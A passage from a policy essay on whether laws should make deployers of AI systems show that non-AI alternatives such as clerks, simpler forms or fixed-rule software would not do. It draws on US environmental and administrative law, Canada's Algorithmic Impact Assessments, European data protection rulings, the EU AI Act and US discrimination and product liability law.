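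An AI law should let courts suspend a system, which is usually easier than stopping a half-built dam. The county can turn off its agent in an afternoon if it still has people who can decide applications. If it has already let the clerks go, suspending the agent would also stop the payments, and a judge weighing the disruption would probably leave the agent running. The law should therefore make deployers keep their old method available until the deadline for a challenge passes. A judge could also suspend only the agent's power to refuse applications and let it keep approving them.

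Courts would have to act much faster than they do now. Dobkin cites a median of 23 months for a NEPA lawsuit, and by then the agent would have decided thousands of cases. A specialised tribunal might be quicker. The Interior Department has an appeals board of its own, which put on hold the approval of the first data centre on federal land, in Nevada. Law360's *Interior Board Stays BLM Data Center Approval In Nevada* reports that officials had relied on a review written for a solar power plant, and that the board thought the challengers were likely to show a violation. An AI law could combine advance notice with a power to suspend:

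> A deployer shall publish its comparison at least 45 days before launch. If the comparison omits a reasonable non-AI alternative, a court or the regulator may suspend any function that the comparison was meant to justify.

### The Stonehenge road

English courts can still cancel an approval if the decision-maker failed to consider alternatives, and a dispute over Stonehenge shows how much that can achieve. The government wanted to replace the A303 road past the stones with a dual carriageway, part of it in a two-mile tunnel. At the western end, the road would leave the tunnel through a deep open cutting inside the World Heritage Site. The planning inspectors recommended refusal because the scheme would permanently harm the site. The transport secretary approved it anyway in November 2020.

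Campaigners sued, and in July 2021 the High Court quashed the approval. English planning law doesn't usually require a minister to consider alternatives to an acceptable scheme. Mr Justice Holgate held that this case was exceptional because the scheme would harm a World Heritage Site and less damaging designs existed, including a longer tunnel and a cover over the cutting. The minister therefore had to compare those designs with the proposal. He also found that the minister hadn't properly considered the effect on every heritage asset.

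A new transport secretary considered the alternatives, rejected them and approved the same road in July 2023. The campaigners sued again and lost, first in the High Court and then in the Court of Appeal in October 2024. A new government had already cancelled the road in July 2024 to save money.

The 2021 ruling made the government compare the designs but didn't change its choice. It also delayed the road by three years, during which the politics of public spending changed. Opponents of the road would call that a success, while its supporters would cite it as a good example of how delay can end a project that has passed every legal test. A three-year delay would affect AI even more, because the product would be obsolete before the deployer could use it.

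### Does the threat of lawsuits do more harm than good?

Many supporters of clean energy backed BAAJA because lawsuits delay wind and solar farms as well as coal mines. Joule Post cites a 2025 study by the research group Resources for the Future, which covered projects that had completed a full impact statement. Opponents sued over nearly a third of the solar projects and half of the wind projects. Challenged projects took 53 months to start operating, and the others took 38. If lawsuits caused the whole difference, they would add about five months to the average solar project in that group. Some of the difference would probably exist without lawsuits, because large and unpopular projects are slower to build and more likely to be challenged.

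The Breakthrough Institute studied the cases that reached the appeals courts from 2013 to 2022 and found a much longer average delay of 3.9 years for energy projects. These were the longest disputes, so the figure doesn't describe a typical challenge. Agencies won 71% of the energy cases, so many projects waited years for a court to rule for the agency.

Defenders of the lawsuits reply that agencies win so often because the threat of a suit makes them do the work. The history partly supports this. Dobkin writes that after *Calvert Cliffs*, agencies studied a broader range of effects and defined their alternatives better. New regulations arrived in the same decade, though, so the improvement can't be credited to the courts alone. A letter from environmental law scholars to the House of Representatives, *The Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026* (2026), adds that agencies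 were already finishing impact statements faster while courts still had all their powers. But those times don't include lawsuits filed after a statement was finished, so they only partly answer the complaint about delay.

The best response to both arguments is to make lawsuits faster without making them pointless. BAAJA's 150-day deadline prevents a surprise lawsuit in year five and puts little burden on anyone who was following the matter. The ban on cancelling approvals goes further and removes the main reason to fear any lawsuit. BAAJA is only days old, so nobody can yet measure how agencies will respond.

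With AI, a slow court can do harm whichever side is right. Suppose the county decides 1,000 rent applications a month, its clerks get 9% of them wrong and the agent would get 4% wrong. Keeping the agent switched off for a 23-month lawsuit would cause 1,150 additional mistakes:

1,000 × (9% − 4%) × 23 = 1,150

If the error rates were reversed, letting the agent run during the lawsuit would cause the same number of mistakes. Neither an automatic halt nor an automatic right to continue is safe, so the law should give judges a short deadline and let them decide early which method to use until they rule. A ruling within two months would limit the mistakes to about 100.

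### A general duty that may already cover government AI

The Administrative Procedure Act's ban on arbitrary decisions also creates a weaker duty to consider alternatives, which applies to federal decisions unrelated to the environment. *Responding to Alternatives*, an article in the *Michigan Law Review*, describes how the Supreme Court has relied on this duty in important cases, including the following two.

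The US government once required new cars to protect passengers automatically, with either airbags or seat belts that fastened themselves. Most manufacturers chose the belts. When officials realised that drivers could easily detach them, the highway safety agency scrapped the whole requirement. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court ruled against the agency because it had never considered the obvious alternative of requiring airbags.

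*Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California* (2020) was about a programme that gave immigrants who had arrived as children protection from deportation and access to certain benefits. The first Trump administration ended both, but its reasons applied only to the benefits. It hadn't considered keeping just the protection, and the court held that this omission alone made the decision arbitrary.

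Agencies don't have to answer every possible alternative. *Responding to Alternatives* proposes that they should normally answer serious suggestions from outsiders, explain why they rejected the status quo, and consider keeping the separate parts of any policy they abolish. The agency should state its criteria and use them to explain why its choice is better, not just include a stock sentence saying that it considered an option and rejected it. But the article would rarely make an agency answer an alternative that nobody raised in time, and it would let an agency stop searching once it has found a policy that is good enough, if the statute allows that.

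Suppose the federal housing department issued a rule that replaced human caseworkers with an AI agent for all rent assistance decisions. It would probably have to explain why it wasn't keeping the caseworkers. Under *Regents*, it would also have to consider letting the agent approve applications while people went on deciding refusals, since human review of refusals is a separate part of the old system. A charity that wanted the department to consider a shorter application form should propose it in its comments, with evidence. If the department ignored all this, a court could cancel the rule, because BAAJA's limit on remedies applies only to violations of NEPA.

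This duty has large gaps, though. Courts can generally review only an agency's final decisions. Buying software for internal use often won't count as one, so the first chance to sue may come when the agent refuses somebody. That person can argue that the refusal was arbitrary, but the judge will review that one application, not the decision to automate. The Administrative Procedure Act also doesn't apply to private firms, states or counties. The tenants in the county example would have to rely on state law, whose standards for reviewing official decisions vary, or on a statute that expressly requires the comparison.

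## Governments that already must compare AI with other options

Canada's federal departments must state publicly whether they considered non-automated options before using automation in decisions about people's benefits, permits or jobs. The requirement comes from the Directive on Automated Decision-Making, an internal policy that took effect in April 2019. The directive covers systems that make or support official decisions affecting someone's rights, privileges or interests, whether they use machine learning or fixed rules. Departments must complete a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, and publish the results.

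### Why Canada chose questions over a rule

At first the questionnaire asked what a department hoped to gain from automation, such as lower costs, but not why it needed automation to do so. *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision-Making 3rd Review*, a 2022 consultation paper by Bitar, Hall and Deshaies, proposed that it ask both. The three worked on the team that oversees the directive, but the paper didn't represent the government's official view. About 80% of federal institutions were exploring AI in 2019–20, with more than 300 projects among them, and Bitar and colleagues thought some were attracted by AI's popularity and had no clear need for it.

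They could have adapted a test from Canada's privacy commissioner, who had advised that a contact-tracing app should meet a specific need, go no further than that need requires, and have a good chance of working. Instead, they preferred to add questions "for project leads to reflect on and address", because general criteria would be difficult to define and apply consistently. They expected the published answers to start a public discussion about the merits of automation, and thought courts might use the answers when reviewing automated decisions.

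No single error rate would suit both a passport office and a benefits office, because they would weigh speed against errors differently. But the wetlands and chemicals rules also use general tests, which officials apply case by case. The government could also require departments to give the cost and error rate of each option, without itself deciding in advance which figures are acceptable. Canada asked for neither, so its version is weaker than even the procedural duty in US environmental law, which requires an agency to describe the options it compared.

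### What the form asks

The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) gives the current wording. The department answers yes or no to "Have alternative non-automated processes been considered?" If it considered any, it explains why it preferred automation. It then selects from a list the consequences of not deploying the system: no service at all, slow or inefficient service, excessive cost, lower quality, missed performance targets, or something else.

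A department that answers "no" to the first question doesn't have to explain why, because the follow-up applies only to those that answer "yes". No department has to name the alternatives. The word "non-automated" also excludes fixed-rule software, one of the most useful options, because the directive treats it as automation. A department that wants an AI agent can therefore answer both questions fully without considering simpler software. The 2022 draft had the same gap, since it asked about "manual" processes.

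Every consequence named in the list is a harm, so a department that expected fewer wrongful refusals without the system would have to write that under "other". Congress wrote the same defect into the US no-action alternative in 2023.

The 2025 revision improved the baseline. Departments now have to state their service standards or performance targets, how well they meet them, and how they expect the system to change that. They also have to report any problems with the existing service that clients, journalists, auditors or parliamentary committees have raised. The form also has a question about whether a non-automated alternative would be available during a long outage. The county office in the running example would have to record its backlog and its clerks' performance before claiming that an agent would help. But the form still doesn't require the same figures for any other option.

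### How the answers are scored

The questionnaire scores a system's risk. According to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, the 2026 version has 65 risk questions worth up to 169 points. The score, as a percentage of the maximum, puts the system in one of four impact levels, and higher levels bring more safeguards, such as review by outside experts.

In the published assessments discussed below, answering "yes" to the question on alternatives adds no points, and the written explanation isn't scored. A department that tested several alternatives thoroughly would get the same score on this question as one that considered them only briefly. In two of the assessments, answering that service would be slow or inefficient without the system added two points. This makes some sense in a risk score, because a system's failure hurts people more when they depend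 on it, but it doesn't measure whether the system was the best choice.

The two points from this answer change a system's level only if its score is near a boundary. Under the 2026 scale, a system with 42 points scores 24.9% and falls in Level I, while one with 44 points scores 26.0% and falls in Level II.

Departments can lower their risk score by adding protective measures. A separate set of 41 questions, worth up to 77 points, covers consultation, data quality, procedural fairness and privacy. A department that earns at least 80% of those points has its risk score reduced by 15%. Keeping an audit trail can therefore help lower the score, but analysing alternatives well cannot.

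The Secretariat also tells departments to select the lowest-scoring option when they don't know the answer to a question, which makes a system look safer. Canada could do the opposite, as the wetlands rule does, by scoring "unknown" as high as the worst answer.

### The Employment Insurance model

Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* describes a model for sorting old unemployment benefit claims. When new information arrives about a claim, such as a record from an employer, the department may have to recalculate the benefit. These recalculations have averaged about 300,000 a year since 2013, and during the pandemic the number rose to more than 1.7 million. The model predicts whether each recalculation would raise, lower or not change the benefit. The department can then close the claims with no predicted change and send the others to officers.

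The department answered that it had considered non-automated processes. Asked why it preferred automation, it wrote that the model "aims to reduce the backlog of recalculation work items" and would let officers concentrate on important cases. The same paragraph, word for word, is also its answer to five other questions:

- what public benefits it expects
- what improvements it expects from automation
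- why the effects of a decision would be brief and reversible
- why the effects on rights and freedoms would be small
- why the effects on equality, dignity, privacy and autonomy would be small

The paragraph mentions no alternative. Any office with a backlog could give the same reason, and reasons this generic are a strong sign of perfunctory compliance.

The rest of the assessment suggests non-AI options. The department attributes the extra work to electronic employment records and, during the pandemic, to measures that simplified the process. It could therefore have asked whether every new record needs to trigger a recalculation. It also said that the model's assessments require no judgement or discretion, which makes fixed-rule software an obvious candidate. Such software might find the unchanged claims by applying the benefit formula to the new information, without predicting anything.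 This might fail, for example if the records are too inconsistent, but the published answer gives no sign that anyone tried it.

The choice affects people's money. The department puts the model's accuracy at 90% for claims where the benefit stays the same. That could mean that 90% of the claims it marks as unchanged are unchanged, in which case closing 200,000 claims would wrongly close 20,000, including some from people who should have received more. Or it could mean that the model finds 90% of the unchanged claims, in which case the figure doesn't show how many claims would be wrongly closed. The department acknowledges that the worst case is wrongly closing the claim of someone who is owed money, but it rates the economic impact as "little to no impact".

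Officers check a random sample of the claims that the model marks as unchanged, and they recalculate any claim that a claimant asks about. The random checks are a good safeguard. But recalculation on request depends on claimants knowing that something may be wrong, and the department doesn't have to notify them that it uses the system, because the system is scored at Level I.

A reader can't tell whether the model was better than recalculating the old claims with ordinary software. The model may still have been a good choice. If officers can't process every old claim, sorting them by likely effect is sensible, and some people may get money sooner because of it.

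### Three other assessments

The other assessments compared here cover work permits, the pay of federal employees, and hiring. They vary in how much they disclose about alternatives.

| System | Alternatives named in the answer | Main reason for automation | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employment Insurance model | None | Smaller backlog | I |
| Work permit sorting | None | Speed, better use of staff | II |
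| Pay assistant | Current manual work | Manual work can't keep up | II |
| Interview scoring | Interviews by people, recorded interviews without automated scoring | Time, cost, less human bias | I |

None of the four answers includes a cost or an error rate for any option. The first three systems were meant to reduce a backlog, but none of their answers mentions hiring more staff or shortening a form.

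Canada's immigration department, IRCC, uses software with fixed rules to sort work permit applications from people already in the country. Staff wrote the rules, and the department used no machine learning. IRCC's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* (2023) explains that the software can find an applicant eligible but can't refuse anyone or recommend a refusal. An officer still checks whether the applicant is admissible and makes the final decision.

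This is close to the fixed-rules option recommended earlier for the insurer, and limiting the software to positive findings removes much of the danger. But IRCC says little about the alternatives. It cites an analysis of strengths, weaknesses, opportunities and threats, which found that automation would improve speed and make better use of resources, but it doesn't name the other options or give their results. That analysis was also about permits for recent graduates, while the assessment is for a second tool that handles other work permits. A department can evidently make a careful choice and document it badly, so a regulator who judged systems only by the answer about alternatives would misjudge some of them.

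The pay assistant has a better starting point, because the department asked its staff what was slowing them down. Phoenix, the federal government's pay system, left a large backlog of errors. Public Services and Procurement Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA)* reports that the staff who fix these errors said looking up information by hand was a main obstacle. The assistant collects the relevant records and rules and recommends what to do, then a person decides. In early use on one type of case, it cut staff time per case by an average of 22%.

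That figure would have allowed a real comparison. Someone who needs 22% less time per case can handle about 28% more cases:

1 ÷ (1 − 0.22) ≈ 1.28

For those cases, the assistant is equivalent to adding about 28 workers for every 100 already there. The department could have compared its cost with the cost of recruiting and training those workers, or with the cost of a better search tool that puts each case's records and rules on one screen. The department's only published reason for using the assistant is that manual work isn't keeping pace with new cases. That rules out changing nothing, but it doesn't show that AI is better than improving the manual work.

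The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, the department that maintains the questionnaire, gave the most detailed answer. It planned to try Knockri, a product that scores job candidates' recorded answers to interview questions. Its *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* lists two alternatives. The Secretariat rejected having people conduct and score the interviews because of time and cost, and added that automation could also remove human bias. It rejected VidCruiter, a platform for recording interviews, because the platform didn't score them automatically.

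The second reason assumes the conclusion. Automated scoring is a feature of the product that the Secretariat wanted, and treating it as "essential" excludes every option in which people do the scoring. The underlying need was to assess many candidates quickly and fairly. The Secretariat estimated that interviewing 400 people would take more than 400 hours. At that rate, five interviewers working full-time could see the pilot's roughly 350 candidates in about two weeks. Scheduling, or having several interviewers in each interview, would make the process slower and more expensive, and the Secretariat may have been right that it was impractical. But the assessment gives neither the staff time needed for interviews nor the price of the software, so a reader cannot compare them.

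The pilot was better designed than the answer. The Secretariat planned to have people score a sample of the same interviews, compare results between demographic groups and measure the time saved. Candidates could choose an in-person assessment with the same questions and scoring method, and a human resources adviser would review every candidate. This could have produced the evidence missing from the form. The Secretariat predicted that the software would agree with human scorers more closely than they usually agree with each other, but it didn't commit to dropping the product if that prediction failed.

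Four assessments are too few to show how departments usually answer. Only one comes from the immigration department, which had published more assessments than any other by December 2023, according to IRCC's *CIMM* (2023), a reply to a question in Parliament. But the four come from different departments, including the one in charge of the form, and each department answered "yes" without giving a figure to support its choice.

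### Who checks the answers

Departments fill in their own questionnaires, and Level I systems need no outside review, so no outsider had to examine the Employment Insurance model or the interview software. In the interview assessment, the Secretariat answered that the system would not use personal information as input, which added no points. Answering "yes" to that question added four points to both the Employment Insurance and work permit assessments. Yet the interview assessment also lists candidates' email addresses and audio recordings as personal information that the company would collect. An independent reader would probably have noticed the contradiction.

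Level II systems need a review, but another part of the government can do it. IRCC's *Peer Review of the International Experience Canada Work Permit Eligibility Model* describes a review by data scientists at the foreign ministry. They aimed to assess whether IRCC was using the technology responsibly, including by checking its impact assessment and the system's quality. But a reviewer can find that a tool works well without asking whether the department needed it.

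Timing weakens the review further. The Secretariat tells departments to complete the questionnaire at the start of the design phase and again before the system goes live, and to publish the second version as the final result. The first version is more useful for judging whether a comparison affected the choice, because a department can still change its plans easily at that point. Some departments publish early, as the one behind the pay assistant did, but Bitar and colleagues reported that others had published only after launch, and recommended an explicit deadline. Publishing both versions would show whether a department's reasons changed after it built the system.

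A department that breaks the directive can face consequences ranging from extra training to financial penalties for individuals. As of the 2022 review, the Secretariat had taken no disciplinary action under it. IRCC told Parliament in December 2023 that neither it nor its employees had ever been found in breach, and that it had received a perfect score on the questions about the directive in the government's most recent management review. It had published its work permit assessment less than three months earlier. The directive requires a completed form, but the form doesn't require a good comparison, so an assessment with a poor one can still comply.

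People can challenge decisions that affect them. Someone refused a work permit can reapply or go to the Federal Court, and someone whose benefit claim was closed can ask an officer to recalculate it. These routes can correct individual mistakes, but the directive gives nobody a way to make a department consider an option it left out. Bitar and colleagues noted that it also doesn't let people opt out of automated decisions.

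The published assessments also can't show how often the questions lead departments to drop a project. None of the four describes a department giving up automation because another option was better, but the register would probably not include such cases. The directive requires a department to release its assessment before putting a system into use, so a department that hires more staff instead may never publish one.

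### Adding a standard

Virginia's agencies have to show that AI is the best of several options, as Srinivasan and Laird noted. Canada left this standard out. To meet it, an agency has to name the other options and explain why they are worse. The Employment Insurance answer would fail because saying "yes" and describing a backlog does neither.

A standard of this kind still leaves the agency a lot of room. "Best" could mean fastest, cheapest or least likely to harm someone, and an agency that wants an agent will probably choose speed. The Canadian team's worry about general criteria therefore applies to Virginia too. The solution is to fix the measures and let the agency argue about their weight. Canada could replace its two questions on alternatives with one:

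> For each option, including more staff, a simpler process and fixed-rule software, give the yearly cost, error rate, time per case and the source of each figure. Explain why you rejected any option with fewer errors.

The pay department could answer much of this within weeks, since it already measures the time staff spend on each case. The Employment Insurance department would have to do more, but it could start by running both the model and ordinary benefit software on a few thousand old claims that officers have already recalculated, then counting how many people each would have underpaid. If the ordinary software made fewer mistakes, the department would have to explain publicly why it still wanted the model.

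The questionnaire's scoring could also give departments a reason to do this work. If an answer with no figures moved the system up one impact level, the Employment Insurance model would have gone from Level I to Level II. The department would then have had to get a review from an outside expert and tell claimants about the system. Many departments would rather run a short test than take those steps. The government also wouldn't need to approve every system or decide in advance what error rate is acceptable.

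## Private companies: showing that a less harmful means would not do

Canada's questionnaire binds only government departments, and a poor answer about alternatives doesn't stop a department from using its system. Private companies face similar questions about alternatives under laws on data protection, discrimination and defective products. European data protection law is the most demanding, and regulators have used it to make organisations switch off working systems because a badge or a key fob would have been enough.

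### The necessity test in European data protection law

Under the GDPR, an organisation must write a data protection impact assessment before it uses personal data in a way likely to put people's rights at high risk. Article 35 requires the assessment to cover the "necessity and proportionality" of the plan in relation to its purpose. Recital 39, an explanatory passage before the articles, contains the principle behind this requirement. IAPP's *How to interpret Sweden's first GDPR fine on facial recognition in school* explains that an organisation may use personal data only if other methods can't achieve the purpose satisfactorily. Those methods can include a password or a clerk, although the GDPR doesn't mention non-AI alternatives.

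Suppose an insurer in the EU wants an AI phone agent that recognises customers by their voices. The insurer has to show that voice recognition identifies callers reliably (suitability), that nothing less intrusive would do (necessity), and that the benefit justifies the intrusion that remains (proportionality). The plan would probably fail on necessity, because a code sent by text message can identify callers without storing anyone's voiceprint. The burden of proof is on the insurer, since the GDPR requires organisations to be able to show that they comply.

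Much depends on how well the alternative has to work. In *TK v Asociația de Proprietari* (2019), a case about security cameras in a Romanian block of flats, the EU's Court of Justice asked whether less intrusive means could reasonably achieve the purpose "just as effectively". The owners' association had strong evidence that they could not, because it had already tried an intercom and magnetic cards at the entrance, and these had proved insufficient. But the same wording helps a deployer that defines its purpose as speed, because no clerk answers as quickly as an AI agent. Under REACH, the court has rejected the idea that a substitute must perform as well as the original, and an AI law should reject it too.

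The GDPR limits fully automated decisions but makes an exception for those "necessary" for a contract. Under EU regulators' guidance, an automated decision isn't necessary if other effective and less intrusive means exist. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed applying the exception even if a person could make the decision instead, which would remove the most obvious non-AI alternative from the test.

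### Two schools cases

In December 2018, the regional council of Provence-Alpes-Côte d'Azur in southern France launched a trial of facial recognition gates at two secondary schools, under an agreement with the technology company Cisco. The council wanted to help entrance staff, shorten checks and catch impostors. France's data protection regulator objected that badges could achieve the same aims. The region's president accused the regulator of a "dusty ideology", according to *First Ever Decision of a French Court Applying GDPR to Facial Recognition*.

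In February 2020, the Tribunal administratif de Marseille (2020) annulled the decision to launch the trial. It found that the region had neither shown nor argued that badge checks, with video surveillance if necessary, would not be effective enough. The judges asked whether badges would work "sufficiently" well, an easier standard for an alternative to meet than "just as effectively", because a badge check can be sufficient even if it takes four seconds longer than a face scan.

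The region would have lost even without this argument, though. The court also held that head teachers, not the region, are responsible for supervising pupils, and that a signed form didn't prove that pupils under the school's authority had consented freely.

The Swedish case tested a more serious efficiency claim. In a three-week pilot, a school in Skellefteå used a camera with facial recognition to register 22 pupils as they entered a classroom. The local school board said that manual attendance took ten minutes per lesson and that facial recognition would save the school 17,280 hours a year. It also said that the manual records sometimes contained mistakes and that facial recognition was the best of several methods it had tested. Parents had agreed, and the data stayed on an offline computer in a locked cupboard.

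The regulator fined the board 200,000 kronor (about €19,000) and warned it not to continue. According to Datainspektionen's *Tillsyn enligt EU:s dataskyddsförordning 2016/679* (2019), schools can take attendance in less intrusive ways, so filming children in their everyday surroundings was out of proportion to the purpose. The board's risk assessment hadn't examined proportionality. The regulator also noted that the GDPR has no exemption for pilots. A drafter should leave out such an exemption too, because deployers often first commit to a system through a free trial.

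The decision is less convincing as a comparison of methods. The regulator didn't say which other method the school should use, how accurate it would be, or what the lost hours were worth. If the board's figures were right, teachers would spend the equivalent of about ten full-time jobs taking attendance. A regulator could reasonably decide that children's privacy matters more than this time, but it should say so and give the figures. As in Marseille, the plan also failed on other grounds, including the lack of valid consent.

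These two decisions are unusually clear about the alternative. *The Many Shades of Impact Assessments* (Dewitte, 2024) reviewed 177 decisions from 24 countries on the GDPR's duty to build data protection into a system's design. The largest group of decisions criticised organisations for having no risk assessment or an inadequate one. A regulator can more easily find a gap in a document than establish that another method would have worked.

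### Decisions against companies

In February 2024, the UK regulator ordered Serco Leisure, which runs leisure centres, and several associated trusts to stop scanning faces and fingerprints to record when more than 2,000 employees arrived and left. Local Government Lawyer cites the case for its treatment of consent, but the regulator also said that Serco hadn't shown why it needed biometric data when ID cards and fobs were available. Fobs are cheap, familiar and clearly good enough for recording attendance, so Serco had little basis for arguing that it needed biometrics.

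The biggest recent case involves Aena, a state-controlled company that runs Spain's main airports and let passengers board by facial recognition. In November 2025, Spain's regulator fined it €10,043,002 for failing to carry out a proper impact assessment (official gazette, BOE 2026). According to the law firm CMS, the assessment did not show that the system was necessary and proportionate. The regulator also suspended the use of the biometric data.

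Aena (2025) replied that the fine punished the alleged breach of a "formal obligation", and said it would appeal. The regulator did penalise the company for failing to demonstrate necessity, without finding that staff with boarding-pass scanners would have been better. Biometric Update's *Spanish airport operator Aena fined $11M over biometric boarding program* describes the main fault as an incomplete and insufficiently detailed assessment. But if the deployer has the burden of showing that nothing less intrusive would do, an assessment that doesn't show this should stop the project. The suspension probably mattered more than the fine, which was about 0.5% of Aena's profit in 2024.

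Regulators don't treat every use of biometrics alike. ECIJA's *New AEPD legal report on the use of biometrics for access control* (2025) reports that the Spanish regulator, AEPD, used to reject biometric entry checks because less intrusive methods existed, but by September 2025 accepted them in some settings with stronger security. In a legal report on a site essential to public security, the AEPD says that such a site may need special protection, but that the operator must still justify the need in an impact assessment. The board of EU data protection regulators, EDPB (2025), tells organisations to consider less intrusive means before using facial recognition, however effective they think it is.

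Two Australian cases, decided under a different privacy law, show how a company's purpose can affect whether a less harmful means would do. In September 2025, Australia's privacy commissioner ruled against the retailer Kmart, which had scanned the faces of everyone entering 28 shops to catch people making fraudulent returns. One reason was that Kmart had less intrusive ways to deal with refund fraud. In February 2026, a tribunal largely accepted the hardware chain Bunnings' use of the same technology to protect staff and customers from violence and serious theft, although it found that Bunnings hadn't informed customers properly. Checking receipts more carefully can help against refund fraud, but it doesn't help a cashier being approached by a known attacker.

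The GDPR test is limited as a model for AI agents because it concerns intrusion into people's lives through their data. It works best when the alternative uses less data, as when a badge number replaces a face scan. But a clerk deciding a rent application reads the same payslips as an agent would, and may make fewer mistakes without being any less intrusive. A company can therefore argue that the test gives it no reason to prefer the clerk. Regulators could answer that wrongful refusals also put people's rights at risk, but an AI law should name errors and irreversible harm explicitly.

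### The EU AI Act's fundamental rights assessment

The AI Act adds a second assessment, which looks beyond data protection to all the rights that an AI system might affect. Mantelero (2024), in *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act*, traces it to the European Parliament, which wanted it for nearly all high-risk systems, but the other EU institutions narrowed it. Article 27 now requires it of public bodies, and of private companies that provide public services such as education or housing, for most systems on the high-risk list. Any deployer that uses AI to score people's credit, or to assess risk and set prices for life and health insurance, must also do the assessment.

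A private employer that ranks job applicants is therefore outside Article 27 unless it provides a public service, even though recruitment is on the high-risk list. An insurer whose agent handles home insurance claims is also outside it. The duty was due to start in August 2026, but an amendment postponed it to December 2, 2027, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026).

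Article 27 doesn't require the deployer to consider alternatives, such as a clerk or a simpler form. The deployer has to describe how, for how long and how often it will use the system, who is likely to be affected, the risks of harm, the arrangements for human oversight, and what it will do if the risks materialise. It must send the results to a regulator, which is an improvement on the GDPR, where regulators often see an assessment only after someone complains. But Mantelero points out that the act sets no specific fine for breaking Article 27 and leaves penalties to each country, which may exempt its own public bodies.

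Article 27 of the AI Act lets deployers build on the GDPR assessment, which must cover necessity. A life insurer that prices policies with AI will usually have to do both assessments. It will then have to consider alternatives because of the GDPR, which is already in force.

Mantelero would have deployers ask twice in the new assessment whether they need AI. They would first ask right after describing the system, while they can still change their plans. They would ask again at the end, when they know the likely effects on people's rights and can check whether an option without AI would achieve the same results at lower risk. Mantelero takes the first question from Canada's questionnaire and notes that UNESCO's guidance on AI ethics contains a similar one.

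Asking twice is a good idea because the two answers depend on different evidence. Suppose a bank concludes in January that AI credit scoring is better than its loan officers because it is faster. In June, its own assessment finds that the system often rejects people who have recently moved to the country. The bank didn't account for that harm in January, so it now has to reconsider the loan officers, or at least use them for recent arrivals. The phrase "the same results" is the weak point, because if the results include a decision within two seconds, the loan officers will fail the comparison both times. The deployer should therefore compare each option with the need it stated in January, and explain any change in its answer.

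Mantelero also warns against reducing the assessment to a questionnaire. Canada's experience supports this, since one department pasted the same paragraph into six answers.

### Less discriminatory alternatives in the United States

American discrimination law requires a comparison of alternatives when a neutral-looking practice harms one group more than another, which lawyers call disparate impact. Nobody has to prove that the employer meant to discriminate. The Supreme Court recognised the claim in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), where a power company required a high-school diploma and test scores for jobs that people without them were already doing well. Congress wrote the legal test into the employment statute in 1991.

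Suppose an employer's AI tool sends 30% of white applicants to interview but only 18% of Black applicants. A lawsuit would go through three steps:

1. **The applicant proves the disparity.** The applicant has to identify the tool, or another specific practice, as its cause.
2. **The employer proves that the practice is justified.** It has to show that the tool is related to the job and consistent with business necessity, for example that high scorers perform better once hired.
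3. **The applicant proves that there is a better way.** The applicant can still win by showing that another practice would serve the employer's needs with less disparity, and that the employer refuses to adopt it.

The alternative could be a person who asks set questions in short telephone interviews. If these interviews would pass 27% of white applicants and 25% of Black applicants, and predict job performance as well as the tool does, the applicant could win at the third step. The court could then order the employer to stop using the tool.

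The third step is hard in practice because the applicant needs data that only the employer or its vendor has, and would have to estimate how an untried method would perform. In *Watson v. Fort Worth Bank and Trust* (1988), four justices also said that the cost of an alternative is relevant to whether it would serve the employer equally well, which favors an AI tool that scores applicants for a few cents. Under California's housing rules, a landlord whose practice has a discriminatory effect must instead prove that no feasible alternative would serve the same purpose with a less discriminatory effect. That rule is much more useful for AI because the deployer, unlike a rejected tenant, can run the comparison.

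*Jones v. City of Boston* (2016) is an example of a winnable argument. Boston's police department tested officers' hair for drugs, and Black officers failed more often. They argued that the test could give false positives, and proposed that the city follow a failed hair test with a series of random urine tests before dismissing an officer. A federal appeals court held that a jury could find this an acceptable alternative, and sent the issue back to the trial court. The officers' proposal kept the city's technology and added a cheap check run by people, which is also a sensible first proposal for many AI systems.

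When lawyers and regulators look for a less harmful alternative to an AI model, they usually look for another version of the model. The online lender Upstart agreed to let a law firm monitor its lending model for racial disparities. The monitor found a version that it thought would reduce them, but by 2024 the two sides still disagreed about how much accuracy a lender should have to give up. Neither side was comparing the model with a loan officer. This kind of search can make a system fairer, but it doesn't establish whether the company needs the system.

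The court in *Mobley v. Workday*, the best-known AI hiring case, may never have to decide whether a less discriminatory option was available. In 2025, a federal judge let applicants over 40 proceed as a group with an age discrimination claim against Workday, whose software screens job applications. Under *Smith v. City of Jackson*, a 2005 Supreme Court ruling, an employer accused of age-related disparate impact needs only a reasonable explanation other than age, and doesn't have to show that it lacked a less discriminatory option.

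Federal agencies have also largely stopped enforcing the test. In April 2025, President Trump ordered them to give disparate-impact cases the lowest priority the law allows. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which investigates complaints about employers, told its staff to close such cases by the end of September, and in December the Justice Department repealed its own disparate-impact rules for organisations that receive federal money. The 1991 statute is still in force, so workers can still sue, but they have to find the evidence and pay for experts themselves.

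Some states have moved the other way. In July 2025, the student lender Earnest agreed to pay Massachusetts $2.5 million after the state's attorney general alleged that it had failed to test its AI lending model for unfair effects on Black, Hispanic and non-citizen applicants. In December 2025, New Jersey adopted detailed disparate-impact rules that cover automated tools. An employer's risk therefore increasingly depends on which state its applicants live in.

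### A reasonable alternative design

Product liability law makes a similar comparison after someone has been hurt. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, defines a product's design as defective if a "reasonable alternative design" would have reduced the product's foreseeable risks and not using it made the product unreasonably dangerous. In states that follow this rule, the injured person has to prove that the safer design existed. In California, by contrast, once the injured person shows that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer may have to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

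The alternative usually has to be a safer version of the same product. In *Theriot v. Danek Medical* (1999), a patient who blamed screws in his spine for his injuries argued that surgeons could have used methods without screws. A federal appeals court said he was objecting to the surgeon's choice of treatment, not to the design of the screw. The same reasoning would rule out most non-AI alternatives. A claimant could argue that a chatbot should have had an age check, but probably not that the company should have hired counsellors. The law also applies mainly to the developer that designed the product, rather than the deployer that chose to use it.

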